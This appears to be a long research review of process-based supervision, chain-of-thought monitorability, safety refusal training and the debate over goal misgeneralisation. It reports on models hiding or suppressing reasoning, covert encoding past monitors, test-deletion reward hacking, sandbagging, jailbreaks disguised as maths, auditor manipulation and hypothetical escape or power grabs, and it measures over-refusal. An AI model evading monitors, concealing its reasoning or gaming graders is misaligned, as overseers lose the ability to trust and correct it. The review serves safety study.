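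The evidence conflicts on whether outcome-based training makes reasoning less faithful. Chua and Evans found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, and suggest that training against reward models may be one reason ordinary ones are unfaithful. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that outcome-based training improved faithfulness modestly and then stopped helping. But *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. The studies measured faithfulness differently, so they may not contradict each other.

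It also cites evidence that written steps stop influencing the answer 70 to 85% of the way through the reasoning. If that holds for a 100-line solution, a PRM that scores the last 15 lines is scoring text that doesn't affect the answer.

### What models can do without writing

In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in *monitorability*, or how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. Most of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and more often almost none. Monitorability mostly recovered when Astra wrote at length. One exception was a set of health questions in which information that the researchers added shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

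Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In one test, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

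That question needed only a remembered fact. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task required it to reason in writing. Astra also evaded monitors mostly when the researchers told it to. But it can now do a much wider range of tasks without writing anything, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that the length of such tasks may have increased about tenfold.

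Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used tools that read a network's internal state, and that these indicated Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this in its reasoning. Such tools can be wrong, but a suspicion like this could change how a model behaves under supervision, and a PRM would have no text about it to score.

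The trend probably isn't specific to these models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links one cause to progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same relationship. Developers are unlikely to give up better prediction, because it also makes models more capable.

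Supervising a model's actions depends less on whether its written steps show how it reached its answer. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that could see Astra's actions caught much more than monitors that saw only its reasoning. An overseer in MONA can disapprove of deleting a test without knowing the agent's reasons. But some misbehaviour is hard to identify from actions alone. A model that deliberately does badly at safety research may look exactly like one that finds the research difficult.

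### Must developers choose two out of three?

According to an argument from an online forum, developers can have at most two of three things: superhuman ability, a transcript that accurately records how the model reached its answer, and a transcript that people can understand.

The argument's example is chess endgames. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with few pieces by listing all of them, and many of the best moves have no short explanation. A grandmaster could give a readable reason for such a move, such as getting the rook into play, but the move is right because of more variations than anyone could read.

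The trade-off applies to tasks like this, but not to many other superhuman tasks. An AI system could ask Ought's questions about 100,000 medical papers in an afternoon, which no team of people could do, and still explain each judgement in a sentence. Its advantage would come from doing many ordinary steps quickly and reliably.

A supervisor also doesn't need a complete record. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The written reasoning is not fully faithful, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. They therefore aim for monitorability and care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. That standard is sensible for catching misbehaviour but less adequate for a developer who wants to train the reasoning itself, because rewards for the text can't correct a step that the model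 leaves out.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives a reason why capable models might have to write their reasoning down. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which do a limited amount of computation in sequence for each token. If a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On hard enough tasks, a more capable model would then have to write more informative text. But the text only has to be useful to the model, and Korbak warns that it could drift from legible English. Developers could also build models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words.

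The trade-off is not necessary in general, but it is likely to get worse. Better models can do more without writing out their steps, and the tasks that interest developers most increasingly include ones that people don't fully understand. A developer could avoid the trade-off by settling for roughly human ability, which might be enough for a lot of useful safety research. But that would mean giving up the most valuable systems, and the leading developers show little sign of wanting to do that.

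The important question for safety is how much reasoning a dangerous action requires. Deciding to cheat may take very little, so a model could easily leave the decision out of its written steps. Planning a complicated theft over several days probably takes much more, and a model may still have to write down most of the plan.

### Should developers reward the chain of thought?

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising visible bad reasoning can hide it without stopping the bad behaviour. Suppose a coding model writes "I'll just delete the failing test" and does so. Penalising the sentence can teach the model either to stop deleting tests or just to stop writing the sentence. The second is often easier to learn, especially if deleting the test still earns the reward for passing.

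Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that process supervision is inherently safer because it rewards a chain of thought (CoT) that people endorse. OpenAI's policy for reasoning models is now nearly the opposite. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls direct grading of the reasoning one of the clearest risks to monitorability, because models may learn to write misleading reasoning to satisfy the grader.

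The two positions are easier to reconcile in mathematics. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the simplest way for it to produce a valid derivation is to work out the answer as it writes, so rewarding sound steps also trains the reasoning that leads to the answer. But if the model can guess the answer, the same reward may only teach it to justify its guess with a tidy derivation. A process reward model (PRM) would score "I'll assume it's 73 and work backwards" lower than a tidy derivation, although the first describes more accurately how the model reached its answer.

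Some researchers defend milder ways of shaping the reasoning, such as penalising words used with unusual meanings or encouraging a model to think about its safety rules. These methods could keep the reasoning readable, but a developer would still have to check that they hadn't just made it look better.

**In 2026 the leading developers mostly try to avoid grading the reasoning, but they don't always succeed.** Guan and colleagues state that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought, and that it will report monitorability results in future system cards for frontier reasoning models while such monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. An automated check later showed that OpenAI had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating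 inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood attributes an earlier case, with Opus 4, to unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on the reasoning at all, and notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring the reasoning.

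OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in its affected models, which suggests that a small amount of grading may do little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The rest comes from rare thoughts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in the affected training. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those attempts, the grader could have penalised such thoughts in

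1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all attempts. Over a very large training run, that might be enough to teach the model not to mention the goal, while the overall monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood considers this kind of suppression unlikely and puts it at perhaps 3%.

Leaving the reasoning unrewarded doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. Farquhar and colleagues discovered this by accident while studying loan decisions, where one step summarised an application and the next made a decision from the summary. They had meant to penalise summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality, but in one experiment they reversed the sign of the penalty and rewarded them. The result was almost identical to when they applied the penalty correctly. The summaries still didn't mention nationality openly but passed on information about it in a form that the monitor missed.

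The penalty therefore can't have caused the concealment. The researchers suspect that ordinary safety training had already taught the model not to show bias, so it almost never tried an open mention and had little chance to learn that mentions were rewarded. Pressure on the text may still have contributed, but only through earlier training. The text was also a summary for the next step rather than a private chain of thought, which might behave differently.

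Training on final outputs may affect the reasoning in a similar way, because the same network writes both. Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into writing than OpenAI's do, and that this spillover matters more than the accidents. If so, a ban on grading the reasoning protects it only partly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends more broadly that developers consider how all their decisions affect monitorability.

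A different possibility is to reward the reasoning for being informative instead of for looking good. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that has high *mutual information* with the model's own output. If C is the reasoning and Y the output, this is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H measures uncertainty. Suppose someone who sees only a request thinks the model is equally likely to comply or refuse, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets them predict the response with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits.

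Bakker and Anwar tried this method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor. The reasoning of all three became easier to monitor. The method also improved the prediction of unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. It doesn't use a monitor during training, so the model has no monitor to learn to fool.

This is the most promising exception to the rule against rewarding reasoning, but reasoning can predict an output without giving the real reason for it. In the loan experiment, "I will approve this application because the applicant has good savings" would predict the decision perfectly, even if nationality had determined it.

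### Passing on only the text

Ought proposed splitting a task into separate calls that pass on only text. This makes the written steps harder to bypass, because the first call's activations can't reach the second. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues exempted modular systems from their warning. Young also cites Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who found that splitting questions into subquestions made the reasoning more faithful.

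The loan experiment had this structure, though, and nationality still got through. Passing on only text ensures that the information is in the text, but not that a person can see it there. Eight choices between two equally natural wordings, such as "job" and "employment", can encode 2⁸ = 256 messages, enough to identify any nationality. Ordinary training could produce a code like this if it rewards the first call for the second call's success.

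MONA's short-sighted training removes that reward, so the two protections work well together, as long as the overseer's approval doesn't depend on how well the second call performs.

The model also does some reasoning within each call that it doesn't write down. A component that decides whether a trial was randomised might base its decision on the journal's reputation and then quote a suitable sentence from the paper. As models get better at reasoning without writing, more of the process will happen inside each call, and developers will need smaller subtasks to see the same amount of it.

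Developers can also restrict what the calls exchange. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. A form with fixed fields leaves much less room than a free summary, but it may have no field for an unusual detail that should have changed the decision.

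## Has rewarding steps made models safer outside mathematics?

Since late 2024, researchers have applied process-based supervision directly to safety. Most train language models to refuse harmful requests and measure two kinds of failure. *Harmful compliance* is the share of harmful requests a model helps with, and *needless refusal* is the share of harmless requests it turns down. Both matter because a model could avoid harmful compliance entirely by refusing every request.

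Several of these methods have greatly reduced compliance with harmful requests. But in most of them a judge scores the final answer or the whole attempt, so their results provide less evidence about rewarding individual steps than the methods' descriptions suggest.

### What the grader sees in deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 and its other early reasoning models to follow its safety policies. The training has four stages:

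1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show a model a request together with the relevant part of the written policy, and have it reason about the policy before it answers. A judge model with access to the policy filters the results.
3. Delete the policy text from the examples and train the model to imitate the rest, including the reasoning. The model learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
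4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same judge to supply rewards.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. o1 decodes the message, notices the trick, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI calls this a combination of process- and outcome-based supervision, though how well that description fits depends on when the judge sees the reasoning. According to BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI, the judge sees the reasoning when it picks examples for imitation, but only the request and the final answer during reinforcement learning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide bad reasoning. *SaRO* (Mou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also describes the reinforcement learning as relying solely on outcome rewards.

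The process-based part therefore trains the model to imitate complete pieces of reasoning, much like DeepMind's training on human-written maths solutions. Nobody scores the individual steps, and no person writes or labels the reasoning.

OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round safety training) without refusing more harmless requests. But these models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the supervised reasoning contributed.

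A small outside test had less favorable results. In *Don't Command, Cultivate*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hid 20 harmful requests inside long fictional scenarios. An early version of o1 complied with 3 and GPT-4o with 7, though o1 also refused 2 of 20 harmless requests and GPT-4o refused none. When the researchers disguised harmful requests as mathematics, o1 complied with 17 of 20. In one of its failures, o1 consulted the policy, concluded that graphic violence was allowed, and wrote a torture scene.

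Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried the method on six small open models, using reasoning from seven stronger ones. The trained models kept some of their original unsafe behaviour, even after reinforcement learning. A model that gave one unsafe answer to a request would often answer the same request safely more than half the time. Successful attacks fell by an average of 22% to 48%, depending on the benchmark, when the researchers picked from eight answers the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. The training seems to have made safe answers more likely without fully removing the unsafe behaviour.

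### Reasoning before refusing

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained open models to reason about safety. They called this *System-2 alignment*, after the psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking. GPT-4o analyzed requests step by step, guided by safety rules the researchers had written, and then classified each request. The researchers kept an analysis only if its classification matched the dataset's label. As a baseline, they trained the same models on the dataset's ordinary answers, which contained no analysis.

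GPT-4 then judged each model's responses to 210 harmful and 210 harmless requests. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B.

| Training | Harmful compliance | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary answers | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Answers with reasoning | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Answers with reasoning, then preference pairs | 4.8% | 13.4% |
| Answers with reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 9.0% |

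Learning to reason reduced both harmful compliance and needless refusals in Llama and in a Mistral model. It also reduced needless refusals in a Qwen model, but made that model less safe because harmful compliance was 39.1%, compared with 31.0% for the baseline.

These figures don't measure the effect of step rewards, because the reward model used in reinforcement learning took only the request and the final answer as input. After that stage, the model handled four more harmful requests safely and answered one more harmless request. The paper proposes a process reward model (PRM) for safety, but only as future work.

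Mou and colleagues came closer with Safety-oriented Reasoning Optimization (SaRO). They first trained models to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning about safety. Next, they took 580 harmful requests from a dataset in which people had marked answers as safe or unsafe, and had AI models write reasoning leading to each kind of answer. GPT-4o split the unsafe reasoning into steps and added a reflection on safety at each one to steer the reasoning towards a safe answer. They then trained the models to favour the versions in which this reflection came earliest.

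If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house, reasoning that stops at "this is someone else's home" would rank above reasoning that lists the tools before stopping.

The next table shows harmful compliance on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and needless refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. LlamaGuard 2, a guard model, judged whether the final answers were harmful.

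| Training | Llama3-8B: harmful compliance | Llama3-8B: needless refusal | Qwen2-7B: harmful compliance | Qwen2-7B: needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, then preferences between answers | 36.20% | 8.91% | 31.80% | 8.26% |
| Imitated reasoning | 23.35% | 7.83% | 27.20% | 3.70% |
| Imitated reasoning, then outcome preferences | 17.35% | 6.74% | 20.80% | 4.35% |
| Imitated reasoning, then outcome and step preferences | 13.75% | 7.39% | 13.30% | 5.22% |

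The last two rows come closest to directly comparing outcome and step signals, because both use the same 580 requests. Step preferences lowered harmful compliance by 3.6 points for Llama and 7.5 for Qwen, and raised needless refusal by less than a point. But some of the improvement may come from extra training, because the models in the last row had another stage with 11,598 examples after the 2,188 based on outcomes. The labels also record only how early a reflection appears, and nobody judged whether each step was safe.

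*STAIR* (2025) gets its step preferences from a tree search, which passes safety information from its rewards back to earlier reasoning steps. Any error in the final score carries over to these preferences, as it does to completion-based labels in mathematics.

### Rewarding the reasoning itself

A reward based only on answers can miss large changes in a model's reasoning. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models after inserting an opening that pushed their reasoning towards compliance. On one benchmark, the share of safe answers from Google's Gemma4-8B fell only from 99.4% to 97.4%, but the share of its reasoning that showed awareness of the danger fell from 89.1% to 52.1%.

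Zhou and colleagues call such mismatches "deceptive safety alignment", which goes too far, because a model that reasons badly and refuses at the last moment is inconsistent but not necessarily deceptive. The mismatch can still do harm. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAVeR²* that the reasoning may contain dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal, so anyone who can read the reasoning gets them.

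To reduce the mismatch, Zhou and colleagues reward both the reasoning and the answer. An AI judge looks for sentences in which the model recognises the harm and responds by refusing, stopping or redirecting. Its verdicts matched people's 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report that training made reasoning and answers much more consistent while preserving helpfulness.

Sun and colleagues divide the reward into four parts, because they think a single safety score invites reward hacking. A language model grades whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether the whole response is free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. For three of the four, another model writes guidelines for each request. The total reward is

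R = R_reasoning + α₁R_harmless + α₂R_consistent + α₃R_useful,

where the αs are weights. They report lower harmful compliance and fewer needless refusals than earlier methods achieved.

This sum has the same weakness as summed step scores. If all the weights are 1, a refusal that scores 0.3 for usefulness and 1 on the other three measures gets 3.3. A response with some malicious content that scores 0.4 on one measure and 1 on the others gets 3.4, so training would favour it. Developers can choose weights that make this less likely, but they have to know how much usefulness a given amount of harm should outweigh.

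Both methods reward text that OpenAI now tries not to grade. The training partly rewards reasoning for looking safer, so neither result rules out that the models learned to write reasoning that only looks safe.

Other attempts to reward reasoning have failed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several ways of dividing reasoning into steps and scoring them, including AI judges and fixed rules. None gave a useful learning signal at any of the three model sizes or on either dataset tested. Even rewards that seemed plausible suited one kind of problem, such as linear algebra, but not another, such as logical inference.

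### Agents and separate checkers

An agent's steps can do damage directly, which makes supervising them more urgent. But *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) notes that researchers usually have no reliable label for the right action at each step, so it has an AI judge score the whole attempt. *RUBAS* (2026) also has a judge score the whole attempt, based on the agent's use of tools, the information it passes to those tools, its final response and its helpfulness. It reports consistent safety gains without a loss of usefulness. The judge considers the intermediate decisions, but the reward is still for the complete attempt.

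*StepSafe* (2026) explains the drawback. A common training method compares several attempts at a task and gives every part of an attempt the same credit:

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

Suppose three attempts earn 1 and a fourth earns 0 because one of its 20 actions leaked a password. Subtracting the average (0.75) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives all 20 actions in the fourth attempt a score of about −1.73, so training discourages the 19 good actions as strongly as the leak.

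Some researchers use step labels to train a separate checker instead of the agent itself. *StepGuard* (2026) is trained on automatically generated examples and checks each tool call before the agent carries it out. *StepSafe* trains a monitor to decide whether an agent should continue, ask for clarification or stop. As in foresight approval, both judge an action before it has consequences. But a checker that only blocks actions doesn't change what the agent was rewarded for in training.

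*AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a process reward model (PRM) for safety. GPT-4o labelled the steps in about 15,000 pieces of reasoning for logical gaps and for reliance on dangerous actions. The PRM chose among eight candidate answers but wasn't used to train the model that wrote them. On the researchers' own test, this reduced the share of harmful answers by Llama 3.1 8B from 42% to 35%. When the model also criticised its first drafts before writing the candidates, the figure fell to 21%. This measure doesn't count needless refusals.

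Four PRMs built for correctness were poor at classifying the safety of steps, with F1 scores of 0.32 to 0.37, compared with 0.82 for the new PRM. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) observes that such evaluators are designed to catch honest mistakes, not reasoning that is unsafe or that an attacker has manipulated.

### What these results measure

A model that refuses to help a fraudster is safer, so the reductions in harmful compliance are worthwhile. But in most of these tests the danger comes from a malicious user, whereas Ought was worried about a system's own incentive to raise its scores. The refusal tests, like the maths studies, gave models nothing to tamper with.

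The training didn't remove that incentive either. In deliberative alignment, reinforcement learning uses a judge's verdict on the final answer to train all the reasoning that led to it, and a model could learn to exploit the judge. Pathmanathan and Huang used the same guard model to reward their models and to grade them, so a model that learned to fool it in training would also have passed the test.

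**None of these studies compared step-level and outcome-level rewards while holding everything else fixed, including the data.** SaRO added data along with its step preferences. Zhou and colleagues compared rewarding the answer, the reasoning, and both under otherwise fixed settings, but they gave each attempt a single score, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of rewarding individual steps. The claim that process supervision is "inherently safer" therefore hasn't been fairly tested, even on refusals.

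Zvi's objection in *On Deliberative Alignment* is broader. He thinks the method works well for getting a model to follow a content policy, but addresses deception only as far as the written rules forbid it. He also points out that OpenAI's tests used jailbreaks designed for models that don't reason about policy. Attackers who know about the reasoning can target it, as the requests disguised as mathematics did.

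### Why safe steps are hard to label

Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that safety decisions, unlike maths problems, often have no clear-cut answer. One of their tests was a request for a sample phishing email, aimed at an imagined victim with memory loss, to train elderly people to recognise fraud. The model trained only to imitate reasoning decided the purpose was legitimate and wrote the email. After reinforcement learning, it refused.

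The dataset labels this request harmful, so the refusal scored as correct. But people who teach fraud awareness need realistic examples, and a sensible overseer might approve the reasoning that led to the email. Two careful labellers could disagree about every step after the first without either making a mistake.

Researchers also disagree about what good reasoning looks like. Zhou and colleagues reward a model for recognising harm in its reasoning, whereas *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tried rewarding harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer, to teach models to recover. The answers soon became safe, but training continued to optimise the reasoning, which had the side effect of making the model refuse more harmless requests.

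The inexpensive labelling methods used in mathematics can't easily be applied to safety. Researchers can group maths solutions by their final answer and compare the groups, but Pathmanathan and Huang point out that safe responses can't be grouped objectively in this way. Completion-based labels would need a judge instead of an answer key.

Harm can also depend on a combination of steps. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines the safety of an action relative to the user's request, everything the agent has done so far and, where available, the description of its tools. An agent may have good reason to open a payroll file and to email a supplier, but emailing the file to the supplier is a leak. A checker with a record of the agent opening the file can block the email, but it can't reasonably label opening the file as unsafe when it happens.

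In longer tasks, the evidence may be scattered across the record. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DRAFT*, found that a conventionally trained judge classified records of agents' behaviour with 63.3% accuracy, while a judge that first condensed each record into an internal summary reached 91.2%. This is a large improvement in judging complete records, but someone who has to approve each action in advance doesn't yet have one.

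*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on harmful goals split into fragments across a long text. Two safety-trained versions of a small DeepSeek model refused every goal they could retrieve directly, but refused less reliably when they had to piece the goal together. Needless refusals also rose from 1.6% for the original model to 41.2% and 36.4%.

Adak and colleagues' PRM had the same trouble with context. In seven-step reasoning, its F1 scores for judging safety were 0.94 at the beginning and 0.93 at the end, but only about 0.73 to 0.76 on the second to fourth steps. It missed the danger of hiking on exposed ridges in a thunderstorm. It also approved tactical advice for footballers playing in an open field during lightning, because the advice itself was fluent and sensible.

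## Could a model trained this way still acquire dangerous goals?

Even a checker that caught every dangerous step would leave open what the model was aiming at. Training rewards behaviour, and very different goals can lead to the same good behaviour for as long as training lasts. (A *goal* here is whatever best predicts a model's choices, including in situations it has never met. A model can have one in this sense without having feelings about it.)

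The debate over this question consists mostly of arguments, not experiments. Much of it concerns a version of process-based supervision that Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, described in 2022. He got the idea mainly from Christiano.

### Think, propose, repeat

In Karnofsky's version, the model spends up to a fixed time thinking about what to do next, does it, and starts again. While thinking, it can read a stored copy of the internet, but it can't send anything out or talk to anyone. When it needs something from the outside world, it proposes a step, such as a request to a person or an email that a simple program can send.

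The developers occasionally stop the model just before a proposal takes effect and judge how sensible the proposal looks. These audits are the only source of reward, and each one adjusts only the thinking the model has done since its previous step.

Suppose the model is working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. It proposes an email to a parts supplier that falsely hints that a rival has offered a lower price. An auditor misses the lie and gives the email 7 out of 10. The next day, the supplier cuts its price by a third. Ordinary reinforcement learning could reward the lie for the discount, and the model would learn to bluff more. In Karnofsky's version, the email keeps its 7 whatever the supplier does, because events in the outside world never change the reward for earlier actions.

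Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, assessed the proposal in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), after a long exchange of comments with Karnofsky to clarify it. He added MONA to the title in 2025 because he regards it as the same idea, although MONA can also reward a step for its immediate results. He thinks the method solves its intended problem but leaves a harder one unsolved and requires a very large sacrifice.

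### A plan or a hope?

Byrnes's first objection was to the idea as he had understood it from Ought's post. In his example, someone asks a model to find a way to make lidar cheaper. The model thinks, then prints step 1, which is to list the technical approaches and the parts each one needs. It thinks again, then prints step 1.1, which is to search the papers and patents and sort them by approach. Auditors check some of the printouts, and they seem able to see exactly what the model is doing.

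But each printout results from thinking that nobody has seen, so Byrnes calls the label "process-based" "almost a shell game". The model could spend the first stretch of thinking planning an escape, then print a plea for help aimed at whoever reads it. Developers can plan to audit the printouts, but Byrnes says they can only "hope" that the printouts reflect everything important going on inside the model.

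This is a good objection to any scheme that relies on reading the steps, and the later research on faithfulness has strengthened it. But Karnofsky's version doesn't rely on legibility. The model could think for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose a single email, and this would still count as process-based supervision in his sense. The protection comes from the model's isolation during those five hours and from the rule about credit. (Ought's version also tries to limit the hidden computation in each step, and Byrnes doesn't assess it.)

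### Small grabs for power

Byrnes distinguishes two ways a model could become dangerous. In the first, it makes a small grab for money, influence or computing power, which helps it do its task better, and nobody notices. Training reinforces the grab, and over time the grabs get bolder and better hidden. In the second, the model behaves perfectly throughout training, then turns on its overseers when it has a real chance of success.

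He accepts that Karnofsky's version deals with the gradual problem. The model cannot seize anything while it is isolated, and it gets no reward for what its proposals later bring about.

A model might still breach its isolation slightly, without intending to, and score better as a result. Byrnes called this far-fetched, or at least something that ordinary computer security could prevent. It looks less far-fetched now that Gui has caught coding models searching whole file systems for leaked answers. If an isolated model found the auditors' marking notes on a shared drive, it could use them to write proposals that scored better, and training would reinforce the search. Byrnes is probably right that security measures can prevent this, but they need more care than he suggested.

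### Persuading the auditor

Audits reward proposals that look good, so the model will learn to make its proposals look better than they are. Byrnes expects it to start by explaining why each step is worthwhile. The explanations would then become more elaborate and subtly manipulative, and even include disinformation on points the auditors can't check.

Byrnes and Karnofsky both consider this manipulation less dangerous than it sounds, because a model that learns to charm its auditor is learning to raise one score. Training gives it no extra reward for acquiring money or allies, or for persuading the auditor to help it escape. Karnofsky doesn't think overselling is the kind of habit that leads to an AI catastrophe, and Byrnes, after some hesitation, agrees.

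That is a reasonable view of the habit, but the proposals themselves can still do harm. If a slick explanation gets a destructive command past an auditor, the program will run the command. And most proposals never reach an auditor, because the audits exist to train the model and not to screen everything it does. Suppose auditors look at a random 2% of proposals. If the model makes 50 bad ones, the chance that they see at least one is

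1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Over a long training run, that may be enough to discourage the habit. But a single irreversible act would have a 98% chance of going ahead unseen. Developers could have a separate checker read every proposal, though this would be an additional safeguard.

Byrnes acknowledges that a model with a lot of practice at predicting auditors might also get better at manipulating people in general. Anthropic's model that went from hacking coding tasks to sabotage shows that learning to game a score can lead to other kinds of misbehavior, but we don't know whether overselling a proposal would spread in the same way. Karnofsky and Byrnes are probably right to worry less about persuasion if the model cares only about the next audit, but a model with longer-term aims would have a reason to use its persuasive skill elsewhere.

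Byrnes thinks the auditor's limited knowledge also greatly limits what the model can do. In one example, the lidar model reports that it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. The purchase is sensible if the report is true, but the model has learned to write whatever scores well and may already be able to calculate the limit. The auditor can reward only the questions that seem worth asking, whereas much of the work in a large project is resolving one's own confusion. Byrnes suspects that models trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. This seems too pessimistic, since wasting $225 does little harm and an AI auditor could read the whole record of a project. His argument is stronger when finding something out takes months or costs millions.

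### Goals that fit every audit

Byrnes's main worry is goal misgeneralisation. To predict what an auditor will think of a step, the model has to predict what the auditor expects the step to lead to. An auditor of the lidar project will like steps that seem likely to make sensors cheaper, so the model has to form its own predictions about which steps will do that. It will tend to score higher on the steps it expects to make sensors cheaper. Byrnes therefore thinks the model will probably acquire goals about some of the later results themselves, as well as about the auditor's opinion.

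Three hypothetical lidar models differ only in their goals. After years of ordinary work, each gets an unexpected chance to take control of a supplier's factory unnoticed.

| Aim | Behaviour in ordinary audits | Response to the chance |
|---|---|---|
| A good score on the next audit | Proposes sensible steps | Leaves it alone if an auditor would object |
| Cheaper lidar by acceptable means | Proposes sensible steps | Leaves it alone |
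| Cheaper lidar by any means | Proposes sensible steps | Takes it if the plan looks likely to work |

Byrnes accepts that training will correct any model that gives up a good audit for a later gain. But a long-term aim doesn't ordinarily conflict with getting a good audit, so each good audit reinforces that aim along with everything else that produced the proposal. The correction comes only after the model has acted against its overseers, and a very capable model might need to do that only once. Byrnes also suspects that these learners have a "finders keepers" quality, meaning that if several goals fit the past rewards equally well, the first to form tends to stay.

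Long periods of private thinking add to the problem. A model will write better proposals if it can plan ahead, invent new strategies, notice what it is confused about and predict how the audit will go. Training therefore strengthens these abilities, which the model could also use to make its next proposal the first move in a plan against its overseers. Byrnes would be much less worried if each step involved only a little hidden computation, but he doubts that a model limited in this way could do much useful work.

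Karnofsky agrees that goal misgeneralisation could still happen, but in a reply that Byrnes quotes, he calls it "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding the pursuit of unintended outcomes. His reasoning is clearer in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, his summary of an exchange with Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The two agreed that when developers use mostly outcome-based training to push models towards creative feats that people can't manage, the training encourages aims that are useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. They also agreed that it teaches a model to avoid obviously dangerous acts only when overseers would notice and penalise them. Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision should weaken the first effect, because a step isn't rewarded for the resources it later brings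 in. It does less about the second, because auditors can't penalise what they don't notice.

### Could the work itself produce the goals?

Soares thought the danger would arise even without rewards for outcomes. He and Karnofsky discussed a hypothetical language model, about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, that learns to imitate an AI safety researcher called Alice. The model is trained almost entirely to predict text, with perhaps ten episodes of reinforcement learning at the end to direct it to the task.

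At first, the model can predict what Alice will do from simple patterns. If she has just finished examining one neuron in a network, she will probably examine another. But as her research advances, the model has to predict how she will respond to problems nobody has faced before. Soares argued that it could do this only by acquiring some of her general habits, such as asking what she is really trying to achieve, keeping her options open and removing obstacles. Once the model is doing new research by itself, the same habits might lead it to revise its goals in strange ways and then remove obstacles to them.

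Alice's decency is harder to learn from text. She doesn't murder people for their money, but neither would a sensible person who secretly wanted to fill the world with paperclips, because murder would be an ineffective way to pursue that goal. A model could therefore predict her behaviour in ordinary life without learning what she values. Soares was about 85% confident in his view of the difficulty, while Karnofsky thought that view was possible but much less likely to be right.

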